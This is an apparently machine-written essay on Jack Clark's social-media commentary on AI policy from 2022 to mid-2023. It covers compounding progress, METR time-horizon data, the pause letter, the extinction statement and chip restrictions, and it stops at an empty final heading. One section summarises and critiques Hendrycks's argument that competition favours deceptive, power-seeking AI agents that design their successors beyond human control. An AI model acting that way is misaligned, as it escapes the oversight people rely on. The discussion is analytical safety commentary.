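# Jack Clark's commentary on X after ChatGPT, December 2022 to mid-2023

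## Who Jack Clark was in late 2022, and what survives of his posts

Jack Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. When its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, at the end of November 2022, Clark led Anthropic's policy team and wrote a weekly newsletter on AI research. He also argued about AI on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, often in threads of linked posts. Over the next eight months he posted about how fast AI was advancing, who controlled it, and what governments could usefully do about it.

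Clark was a reporter before he joined OpenAI. Introducing him in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen said that Clark came from Brighton, had a background in the humanities and had worked at Bloomberg. Clark writes in *About*, the biography on his own site, that he covered distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for publications from The Register to Bloomberg Businessweek. According to Sizzltek wiki's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, he worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, first in strategy and communications and later as policy director. He also co-wrote the May 2020 paper on GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. Thompson (2023), in *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next*, dates the break with OpenAI to December 2020, when its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left with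 other researchers. In January 2021 Clark and six other former OpenAI staff incorporated Anthropic.

Alongside these jobs he wrote Import AI, a newsletter that explains new research papers to a general technical readership. A typical issue, *Import AI 320*, covers topics from a leak at Facebook's AI lab to Google's speech recognition models for more than 100 languages. He also co-chaired the AI Index, a Stanford project that reports each year on the state of AI, and sat on the committee that advises the US government on AI. On his site, Clark says most of this work is meant to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, because he believes closing information gaps helps keep society stable. He also co-founded a company with a commercial interest in how governments responded to AI, and both that interest and his stated purpose are relevant to reading his posts.

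Four terms recur in what he wrote, and he had used or described the ideas behind all of them in testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, likened such models to Swiss Army knives because a single one could write code, edit text, summarise documents and answer questions. Training one took hundreds to thousands of specialised chips running for months and cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. By Clark's figures, the compute behind the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s, and industry had overtaken universities in running most of them.

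Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Clark, who used the older label "open source", pointed to GLM-130B, from a research group linked to Tsinghua University in China, as the best such language model of the day. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers need evaluations because they do not fully know what they have built. For example, outside users discovered that GPT-3 could do basic programming.

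### The thread of August 2022

On 6 August 2022 Clark (2022) promised his followers one "spicy take" about AI policy for every like, and he delivered about eighty. The post apparently drew far more likes than that. In a recommendation preserved in Scene Wiki's *Jack Clark*, the blogger Scott Alexander warned his readers not to expect 1,602 takes, and joked that an AI policy leader whose plan failed in an extreme scenario was probably a metaphor for something. Alexander also called Clark very knowledgeable, with a perspective somewhat different from his own.

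The thread is the fullest surviving statement of Clark's views before ChatGPT, and a handful of its claims are central to those views. The takes come in no particular order, and many concern office politics, such as companies keeping their policy staff away from their engineers.

His largest worry was that Western governments had fallen so far behind the frontier that they did not know how to regulate AI, and perhaps could not. He wrote that AI was progressing at something like a thousand times the rate at which governments built capacity. No secret government team in the West was building very large general models. Anyone with enough compute could already see the kind of model that would be everywhere in three to five years, which gave them a "crazy" information advantage. Clark rejected the view, held by some people in AI policy, that it was safer to keep governments ignorant and let companies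 proceed alone.

Anthropic's own history gives this some support. By Thompson's timeline, the first internal version of Claude finished training in the same month as the thread, and the public got a Claude model seven months later. So there was an information gap, though in this case it was much shorter than three years. Clark made an exception for China, which he thought surprisingly good at regulating synthetic media. In April 2023, as Meyer reported in *The U.S. government would like to know...* (2023), China unveiled strict rules for generative AI on the same day that a US agency only asked the public for comment. This partly fits Clark's view, but asking for comment is an ordinary first step for an American agency, and Meyer described the Chinese rules as censorship of what goes into and comes out of the models. Issuing such rules quickly doesn't show that a government has been quick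 to understand the technology, which is what Clark wanted.

Clark argued that expensive AI is undemocratic, largely regardless of anyone's intentions. Building at the frontier takes capital, which companies have, so companies build the models and a small number of them "rewire the world". Money also gives companies influence over the rules, because they can pay people to attend meetings year after year while most citizens have other jobs. Clark allowed that companies might be among the most effective builders of decent AI systems, since they move quickly and answer to fewer people than governments do, but he considered this a failing of society. He attributed 95% of AI policy's immediate problems to who holds power under capitalism, and added that "you literally can't do anything about it".

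That last step does not follow, because high costs shut out individuals and most universities but not states. Less than eight weeks later, Clark urged the Senate to back the National AI Research Resource, a shared public computing facility for academics, and pointed out that particle physicists already had large experimental facilities. High costs also do not protect a leader for long. In the same testimony, he noted that Huawei had published the first public replication of GPT-3 in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI's paper, and that firms in Korea and Israel followed. A good part of his argument still holds, though, because these organisations were also well funded, and replication moved control from one company to several rather than to the public.

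The thread is blunter about competition between the labs. Clark wrote that many people who develop advanced AI feel they are in a race, and that half of them desperately want to change the dynamics and stop it, while some privately just want to win. He attributed this partly to selection, since people with power in AI, as in any field, have mostly got there by winning races and find the habit hard to give up. He added that intellectual property and antitrust law discourage companies from coordinating on socially useful projects, and that organisations rapidly gathering money and power have little incentive to shed either. He offered no names or data, and "half" is an insider's impression, which has some value, but Anthropic was itself in the race. Clark seems to have recognised this difficulty, remarking that pretty much everyone in AI believes they are one of the good people and that this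 is statistically unlikely.

He also thought that lawmakers were writing rules that relied on measuring tools nobody had invented. In his example, policymakers assume that someone can accurately measure whether a system is fair, then draft regulations that no existing technology can enforce. This is too strong as a universal claim, and Clark gave a counterexample in his Senate testimony. After a study named Gender Shades exposed harmful biases in commercial face recognition, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, revised its test of such systems to give finer-grained results that took account of users' demographics. A usable test therefore did exist for one narrow task. General-purpose models are harder to test because nobody can list beforehand everything they might do. Developers must find the unwanted abilities after training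 and before release, a job Clark called "possibly intractable" in the thread.

Clark was more cheerful about how to persuade officials. He wrote that showing them a real system live would have a hundred times the impact of a polished memo. Few companies do this because they are afraid of unscripted demonstrations, although policymakers dislike choreographed ones. Clark took his own advice in September, when a footnote at the end of his Senate testimony disclosed that an Anthropic model had written the conclusion, apart from some added language and a few changed words. This was a neat demonstration but a weak test of the model, because Anthropic chose the task, the passage thanks the senators and repeats the recommendations, and nobody in the room learned how often the model failed at it.

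Clark also relied on graphs. He estimated that he spent 30% of his life turning data points from research papers into charts, because he thought the best way to change policy was to "create facts, then push them into the discourse". He believed officials stop listening when someone argues mainly from rhetoric. His Senate testimony is full of such facts. It says that Chinese teams wrote 58% of the top papers on re-identification (recognising the same person across different security cameras), and that China filed 51% of the world's AI patents in 2021. But a number can be persuasive without measuring the right thing. The same testimony also includes figures that could support a claim of American leadership, since the United States led in patents granted and received 30% of conference citations, compared with China's 15%. To his credit, Clark gave both sets of figures. The thread itself contains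 very little data, and it uses "95%" and "1000X" loosely to mean "most" and "much faster".

### From ChatGPT to July 2023

The entries below note whether a post by Clark survives, where that is known.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free to use and without warning. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported the following week that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, was temporarily banning answers from the bot because so many were wrong. Searches turn up no post by Clark on the release.
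- 15 December 2022: Anthropic publishes its paper on constitutional AI, a method of training a model against a written set of principles. No post by Clark found.
- 29 December 2022: Clark posts a short thread on language models and fiction, which survives.
- January 2023: Claude is in a closed test through the messaging service Slack, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Improves On ChatGPT But Still Suffers From Limitations*. A thread by Clark survives from 29 January.
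- 12 February 2023: Clark posts a thread on the speed of AI progress, which survives.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI launches GPT-4 and Anthropic launches Claude on the same day, as in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023). No post by Clark on either launch has turned up, though he discussed GPT-4 in Import AI the following week.
- Late March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the pause letter, which calls for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
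- 20 April 2023: Anthropic calls for more federal money for NIST's work on measuring AI, in Anthropic's *An AI policy tool for today* (2023).
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 25 June 2023: Clark posts a thread on restricting chips, which survives.
- July 2023: Clark briefs the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI, and Twitter becomes X.

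### The limits of the record

Little survives of what Clark posted in the period after ChatGPT. The record is mainly archived copies of his threads of 29 January, 12 February and 25 June 2023, plus quotations in the press and in other people's newsletters. His own newsletter, Import AI, fills many of the gaps in the record of his thinking, but he wrote it at greater length and for subscribers, so a passage from it is not evidence of what he told his followers on X.

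December 2022 is the worst gap, because ChatGPT became famous that month. The only thread found from that month is listed on upcarta's *Jack Clark*, a profile that readers compile, and it is not about policy. In it, Clark bets that sufficiently large language models will turn out to compose their own "underlying lore", much as a novelist invents a history that the story only hints at. He does not mention ChatGPT there, but he may have discussed it in other posts. upcarta lists only posts that somebody recommended (three people for the August thread, one for each of the others), so striking or quotable posts were more likely to survive than replies, corrections and passing remarks.

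Clark's caution also distorts the record. In August 2022 he wrote that it was "functionally impossible" to discuss the stranger problems of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) in a public forum such as Twitter. In the February thread, which The Independent quoted, he said he was trying to be "mask off" in 2023. His earlier posts probably understate how worried he was, so a different tone in 2023 doesn't necessarily mean that his views had changed.

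The closest thing to a statement by Clark on the eve of ChatGPT is a quotation that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog on 16 November 2022, two weeks before the release (*12 posts tagged “jack-clark”*). In it, Clark predicted "endless political battles" over which biases a model should display, and expected companies to make a single model behave differently in different markets. Most of the Clark quotations on Willison's page appear to come from Import AI.

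Anthropic's statements as a company also need to be kept separate from Clark's. The Twitter thread about constitutional AI that TechCrunch drew on for its January report on Claude was Anthropic's, and so was the April post on NIST, though Clark, as head of the company's policy team, may have helped write both.

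## Fast progress in private hands: the threads of early 2023 and Claude's launch

Clark's first surviving thread of 2023, from 29 January, is about AI models that compose music. Google had built them and decided not to release them, and Clark wrote that he was "aghast". He discussed the decision at more length the next day in his newsletter, *Import AI 316* (Clark, 2023), where he described MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description or a hummed tune into music. He found the samples astounding, apart from the nonsensical lyrics.

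He thought the public was losing the chance to work out what such models are for. They might help people explore the variety of music and create new kinds, but they might also let companies repackage human creativity as a commodity and anchor culture in the past. Clark expected these questions to stay unresolved while society ceded AI to "a tiny group of companies following the logic of markets". He wrote that Google was afraid to tackle them, and should be. He said "the 21st century is being delayed" because corporations build remarkable things and then decide that the questions they raise aren't worth the risk.

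Clark's complaint when a company declined to use its power was consistent with his worry about companies having that power, because in both cases a few executives make a decision that affects everyone. His alternative was "publicly funded research collectives" that would build and deploy the models. Schneier and Sanders made the fuller case that June in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). They put the computing cost of one competitive language model at upward of $100 million, which a government can afford, and argued that a public programme would be subject to political oversight and give small businesses a model to build on. They conceded that the programme might be slower and produce worse models, but thought wider access justified these drawbacks.

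It is less clear that a public lab would have released MusicLM. Clark reported in the same issue that the stock photo company Getty Images was suing Stability AI over copyright. A public lab would have faced similar legal risks, and politicians would have had to answer for the outcome. Google opened MusicLM to public testers in May 2023, so the delay lasted under four months, and no new public institution could have moved that fast. But the release did not settle Clark's questions about culture.

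His picture of a future "locked up in a datacenter" fits only the expensive models at the frontier. He noted in that issue that training an image generator like Stable Diffusion could cost as little as $160,000, and concluded that many groups would build their own models for some kinds of AI.

### The thread of 12 February and its three papers

Two weeks later Clark (2023) described his "mental model" of AI progress, in which progress was roughly linear from the 1960s to 2010, was exponential through the 2010s, and started to show "compounding exponential" properties in 2021 or 2022. He expected progress over the next few years to be of a kind that "intuitively feels nuts". According to The Independent's *AI has started to display ‘compounding exponential’ progress*, he said there was "pretty good evidence for the extreme part" of this. He went "mask off" that year because he thought there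 was "a very tiny sliver of time" to prepare and that information asymmetries tend to mess things up.

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor who later helped organise the UK's AI Safety Summit, recommended the thread the same day. The Independent presented it alongside a more reserved view from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called the technology "incredibly limited". The two views are compatible, since Altman was describing how good the models were and Clark how quickly they were improving.

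Clark cited three papers. The first, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), describes training a model on its own answers. The researchers gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, questions without answers, and it wrote 32 step-by-step solutions to each. They took the most common final answer, kept every solution that reached it, and trained the model further on those solutions. Answers with many votes were usually right, though a majority can be wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

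Here a model's output feeds back into its own training, so gains could compound. But the main experiment ran this loop only once, and gains compound only if later rounds keep improving the model. Part of the gain also came from making an existing ability easier to reach. After training, the model scored 73.5% with a single attempt per problem, about what it had scored before by voting over many attempts. When the model had to write its own practice questions from ten real ones, accuracy with voting reached only 78.1%, which suggests that a model can't easily do without fresh material from people.

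In the second paper, *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a model to use tools. They started with GPT-J, a fairly small open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it insert requests to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system into ordinary text. They ran each request and kept it only if seeing the result made the next words easier to predict by at least a set margin. Then they trained the same model on the text with the useful requests left in. Here too, the model learned from its own filtered output in a single round.

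The trained model scored 29.4% on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, against 10.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It did less well at looking things up, scoring 48.8% on the TriviaQA quiz questions against 65.9% for GPT-3 without tools. It could not pass the output of one tool to another. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator requests. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 318* that the model "beats hard baselines", including GPT-3, but left out the quiz results. He was more interested in the generality of the method, and proposed thinking of language models as "alien intelligences" that people can teach to interface with the world.

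The third paper, *Mind's Eye*, linked a language model to a physics simulator. According to *PhysMent* (2026), the system turns a written question into simulation code, runs it in the MuJoCo simulator, and adds the result to the text the model reads before answering. The test covered 39 kinds of question across six scenes, such as free fall and elastic collisions. Models answered far more accurately with the simulator's help, though the system could run only one experiment per question.

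These papers don't show that progress was speeding up. Each compares a model with and without one technique, whereas showing acceleration requires measurements over time. The papers do show that developers had found ways to improve models besides making them bigger, and Clark picked ones that proved important. Training on a model's own successful attempts later drove much of the progress in maths and programming, where software can check the answers, and tool use became standard.

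### Testing the claim

An exponential has a constant doubling time. If a capability doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Compound interest already grows this way, so "compounding exponential" is redundant unless it means something more. The natural reading is that the doubling time shrinks.

The doubling time shrinks only if the sources of progress themselves speed up, most obviously because AI helps to build better AI. Combining several steady sources gives a shorter but constant doubling time. If better chips double a model's capability every 12 months and better algorithms double it every 6, together they double it every 4 months, because the rates add (1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4). But if the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 70 months. No real process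 can double without limit in that time, so the curve describes a limited period at best.

The best-known data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated time horizons of about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 5 minutes for GPT-4. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives about an hour for March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The last column below is calculated from the endpoints alone.

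| Period | Horizon at start | Horizon at end | Doublings | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2023 | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 5.1 | 6.7 months |
| March 2023 to March 2025 | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 3.6 | 6.7 months |
| March 2025 to November 2026 | 1 hour | 27 hours (newer tasks) | 4.8 | 4.2 months |

On this measure, the pace of progress did not compound in 2021 or 2022. The doubling time was the same before and after Clark's thread, and shortened later. The endpoints give only a rough date for the change, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

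The doubling time hasn't clearly kept shrinking since then, either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on a revised set. The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This looks more like a single shift to faster exponential growth than a continuing acceleration.

The change of tasks limits what anyone can conclude from these figures. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test a model with a horizon of 27 hours, so METR needed new ones. But the January revision alone cut the doubling time by 18%, and METR thinks the new tasks likely follow a slightly different trend, so a difference of 20 days between two versions is not evidence of acceleration or slowdown.

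The larger drop, from 6.7 months to 4.2, is harder to dismiss. If the old trend had continued, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about 8 hours, so the newer tasks would have to exaggerate it by a factor of 3.4 to explain the whole drop. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but it could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

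Clark also meant more by progress than speed on these tasks. Epoch AI warns that work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

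The strongest evidence for real compounding comes from METR's October 2026 examination of research at Anthropic, Clark's own company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR's main conclusions, including that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. A shrinking doubling time needs this kind of feedback, which came about four years after Clark first thought he saw it.

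In May 2026 Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, at 60% by the end of 2028. In March 2023 he had defended "engineering-based predictions" that name a system and a period, because events can prove them false. The 2026 forecast comes closer to that standard than the February thread because it has a date and a probability, but "recursive self-improvement" covers several different outcomes.

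Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two of these readings. The first is that AI might soon do all AI research, and METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards expecting that. The second is that progress would then keep accelerating, even though the AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power constrains progress immediately, but that it could still do so later. Clark's 60% now looks reasonable and possibly cautious on the first reading, while the second remains much more open.

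### Claude, GPT-4 and the conflict of interest

Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, a month after the thread. It offered two versions, Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant, to businesses and developers who requested access. They could use a chat page or connect their own software to the model. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had already tested it, and most people would use it through products like theirs. Anthropic said Claude came from its research into making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless". In February, The Independent had quoted early testers who called it a serious competitor to ChatGPT, with more natural prose but apparently weaker code.

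Clark did not mention Claude's launch in his newsletter or in any surviving post. In *Import AI 321*, he wrote a long item about GPT-4, which launched the same day. He explained that he rarely covered OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there, but did not add that he now worked for a competitor with a rival product. Regular readers knew this because he had named Anthropic as his employer in the previous issue, but the disclosure mattered most in the GPT-4 item. He did not mention Claude in the next issue, *Import AI 322*, either.

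Clark makes two arguments in the GPT-4 item. One is that the model had a capability overhang, meaning abilities that nobody had yet discovered in a model already on sale. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue" about the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuse. That is probably too sweeping, because developers do test models before release. But overhangs are real, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues include a good example. Before any extra training, the same PaLM model solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems when asked for the answer directly, 56.5% when prompted to work step by step, and 74.4% with voting over many attempts. A tester who had tried only the first method would have badly underestimated the model.

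Clark also argued that GPT-4 mattered more as politics than as technology. He called it "hard power politics rendered via computation" and described it as a knowledge worker whose weights a single company controlled. He compared it to an oil refinery at the start of the oil era and expected a similar political backlash. In the same issue, he discussed a warning by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister, that the UK's public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-grade AI chips for all of science. Phillips estimated that one Californian lab was using at least 25 times the state's entire capacity to train one model. Clark headed his comment "twilight of democracy" and wrote that history shows that when forces outside government develop hard power, the result is either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state.

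The chip figures support his worry about public capacity better than they support the historical rule. He listed antitrust law among the consequences of the oil companies' power, which counts against the rule because antitrust law is neither a revolution nor obviously an overreaction. A refinery is also harder to copy than a model. OpenAI had a direct competitor from the day GPT-4 went on the market. That competitor was also a private company, so the public gained a choice of suppliers but no say in how either model was built.

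That competitor was Clark's own employer. He could easily be called a hypocrite for deploring private control of AI while helping to run a company that sold a private model. The music thread is especially awkward because when he complained in January that corporations were keeping remarkable models to themselves, Anthropic had a finished version of Claude that only selected testers could use.

Anthropic explained why it was building frontier models in an essay that same March. It argued that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models, because some dangers appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. Selling the models helps pay for their expensive training, and a company at the frontier can also influence industry norms and government policy. Anthropic acknowledged that its approach could speed up a race it considered dangerous, and said it had initially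 held back Claude's release and used the model for safety research.

This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Clark had said in August 2022 that no Western government was secretly building very large general models, and a person can work within an arrangement they think is bad while arguing for a better one. The answer is weaker as a justification for selling Claude. The need to study frontier models is a reason to give safety researchers access to them, but a public lab could also provide that access. Every company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can also make the argument from influence, and if they all act on it, the race speeds up.

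Anthropic's position has become harder to reconcile with the February thread in particular, where Clark named information asymmetries as a danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason may well be sound, and few companies have let outsiders see so much. Still, the public now has to take the best evidence on whether AI progress is compounding largely on trust.

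## Pausing, warning of extinction and restricting chips

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4 and Claude. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

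Part of the case for the letter resembles what Clark had been posting since August 2022. The signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and Clark had complained that a few companies were making choices for everyone. He had also estimated that half the people developing advanced AI desperately wanted to stop the race. A joint pause would have let them stop without falling behind their rivals, a risk few would take alone. It would also have been useful practice in case a later model turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI had already accepted part of this reasoning. The signatories quoted its statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come.

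A six-month pause would have set the labs back fairly little. On METR's early estimates, the length of task that models could handle was doubling about every 6.7 months, so the labs would have lost slightly less than one doubling. They could have recovered some of that afterwards, because the letter didn't call for them to stop buying chips or looking for better methods. But such a small setback would also have delayed any danger very little. The pause's value depended on the safety protocols, and six months is not long to write, agree on and audit rules for systems when their developers could not list everything the systems might do.

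Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter didn't define a model's "power" or the method of verification. He also reported the main objections. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who runs an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", because AI was already helping people in education and health care and only governments could enforce a halt. Ng thought letting governments pause technologies they don't understand would set a bad precedent. Clark agreed that governments didn't understand AI, but he wanted them to learn about it.

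Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the letter's premise and thought it fed the hype about AI. Bender thought the real harms were concentrated power, systems of oppression and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment. Narayanan was more concerned about models connected to the internet making mistakes that cost people money or injured them, and he suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Their criticism is strongest against the letter's more speculative passages, such as the one on nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and weaker against its proposals on auditing, liability and watermarking, which would also help with the harms they described.

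Anthropic did not take a side. A spokesperson told Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to AI safety, and pointed to the company's earlier essay on the subject. Early press reports found no signatory from Anthropic, but they are weak evidence because the list later grew to 31,810 signatures. The first version of the list was also unreliable. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained on 31 March that somebody had shared the letter before its planned release, and that people had maliciously added false names.

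### What Clark wrote that week

Clark's next newsletter, *Import AI 323*, came out on 3 April and did not discuss the letter. Its most relevant item was about a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who specialises in testing AI systems and directs the Center for AI Safety. According to Clark's summary, Hendrycks expected many developers to build powerful AI agents that compete with one another. Companies and governments would adopt whichever agents worked best, even if that meant giving up control, and the winners would be deceptive and power-seeking. Once AI systems designed their successors, people would lose influence over later generations too.

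Hendrycks argued that this selection had already begun, because the most successful AI systems had "fewer and fewer safety properties". His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which worked partly by rules that a person could read, whereas nobody can easily read a neural network. This comparison gives his argument only limited support, because a system can be hard to interpret and still behave well. Buyers also select for obedience, because a company gains little from an agent that ignores its instructions. His argument holds only if competition rewards deception that customers fail to notice, which is plausible but not inevitable.

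Clark spent most of his comment defending the author and did not test these steps. He assured readers that Hendrycks "is not a crank" and asked why a scientist would write a long paper that people would mock. He thought the simplest explanation was that "Hendrycks is afraid". That is a good reason to read the paper, but sincere fear doesn't make the paper's conclusion more likely to be true.

The short story that closes the issue reveals more about policy. In it, the people who test AI systems before a great calamity notice strange behaviour, such as a system that starts singing to itself when they try to break it. They can't connect this to any direct harm, so they can only explain their fears through hypotheticals, "which were easy to ignore". Clark compared them to the risk departments of banks before the financial crash, which sensed a problem but couldn't measure it. He said the story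 was partly inspired by red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model fail.

### The extinction statement

Eight weeks later Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. A researcher who fears ridicule may keep quiet about a worry that many colleagues privately share, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence.

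By that standard the statement succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed among the signatories three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Many of these people had not signed the pause letter. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had hardly more nuance, the magazine remarked, but it did not call for a pause.

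That omission was also its main weakness. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, and neither had to do anything differently afterwards. Some critics would have preferred a survey of the signatories' probabilities. The signatories also read the sentence differently. Bruce Schneier later explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". A *Nature* editorial that June objected that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. But concern about one kind of harm doesn't have to reduce concern about another, and the list of signatories doesn't show whether it did.

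At least six of Anthropic's cofounders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Dario Amodei's signature is sometimes taken for the company's position. A copy of the list of signatories from 31 May 2023 includes their names but not Clark's. The copy breaks off before the end, so he may have signed. No post by Clark about the letter or the statement has turned up, but that isn't evidence of what he thought of them.

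### The thread of 25 June 2023

Clark was much more explicit about chips. In a 22-post thread, he argued that if the best idea in AI policy is to deprive people of H100s, the Nvidia chips that developers then most wanted, the policy is not viable. He was answering Simeon Campos, who works on AI safety. That week, Campos had responded to reports that a team had trained Falcon 40B, an open-weight model, in two months on about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by suggesting a limit on compute well below the amount used to train it.

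Such a limit would have reached far beyond the frontier labs. Bloomberg, a financial data company, had just trained its own language model on 512 A100s rented from Amazon. Clark had reported in April that GPT-3, by then almost three years old, took 1.82 times as much compute. Cases like this are behind his political argument that going after chips annoys many people, who push back, and makes the government look like it is picking winners by deciding who may build AI. In his view, it also gives everyone the limit blocks a reason to develop ways around it.

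He thought several of those ways already existed. One was to collect ChatGPT's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. This takes far less compute than training ChatGPT did, and requires only ordinary access to the product.

Another was cheap fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a new purpose). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is small. Training adjusts only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, that is 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

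QLoRA goes further by storing the frozen weights less precisely, typically in 4 bits each instead of 16. Willison's *You can now train a 70b language model at home* described a later system that combined QLoRA with a method of splitting a model across several chips. QLoRA cut the memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters to 35 gigabytes, and two gaming graphics cards could then train it together.

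The last was decentralised training, in which computers in different places train one model together over the internet. If it worked well, nobody would need a large data centre that a government could find. The obstacle is communication, because the machines have to keep combining their updates to the model. A full set of 16-bit updates for a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection, whereas chips in a data centre share theirs within seconds. Researchers reduce the communication needed by exchanging updates less often or compressing them, which usually makes training somewhat less efficient.

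Clark's evidence is stronger on the spread of existing models than on the training of new ones. Imitation needs a stronger model to imitate, and LoRA and QLoRA need a finished one to adjust. Willison stressed that the home system was for fine-tuning and not necessarily for training from scratch. These techniques show that limits on chips can't contain a capable model once its weights, or enough of its answers, are public, but not that anyone could train the next GPT-4 without thousands of advanced chips. Only decentralised training is direct evidence on that, and in 2023 it was far from the frontier.

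Clark's own newsletter had better evidence. In May, *Import AI 328* (Clark, 2023) reported that the start-up Mosaic had worked out how to train a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion for under $50,000, compared with around $300,000 for the original in mid-2022. A sixfold fall in less than a year means that a fixed limit on compute covers less and less. Frontier language models may not get cheaper at that rate, since the first Stable Diffusion left plenty of room for simple savings. But any fall in cost would force regulators either to lower the limit or to accept that more people could build what it was meant to stop. Lowering the limit would also affect more ordinary users each time, so the political resistance Clark expected would grow.

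### Whether chip limits can work

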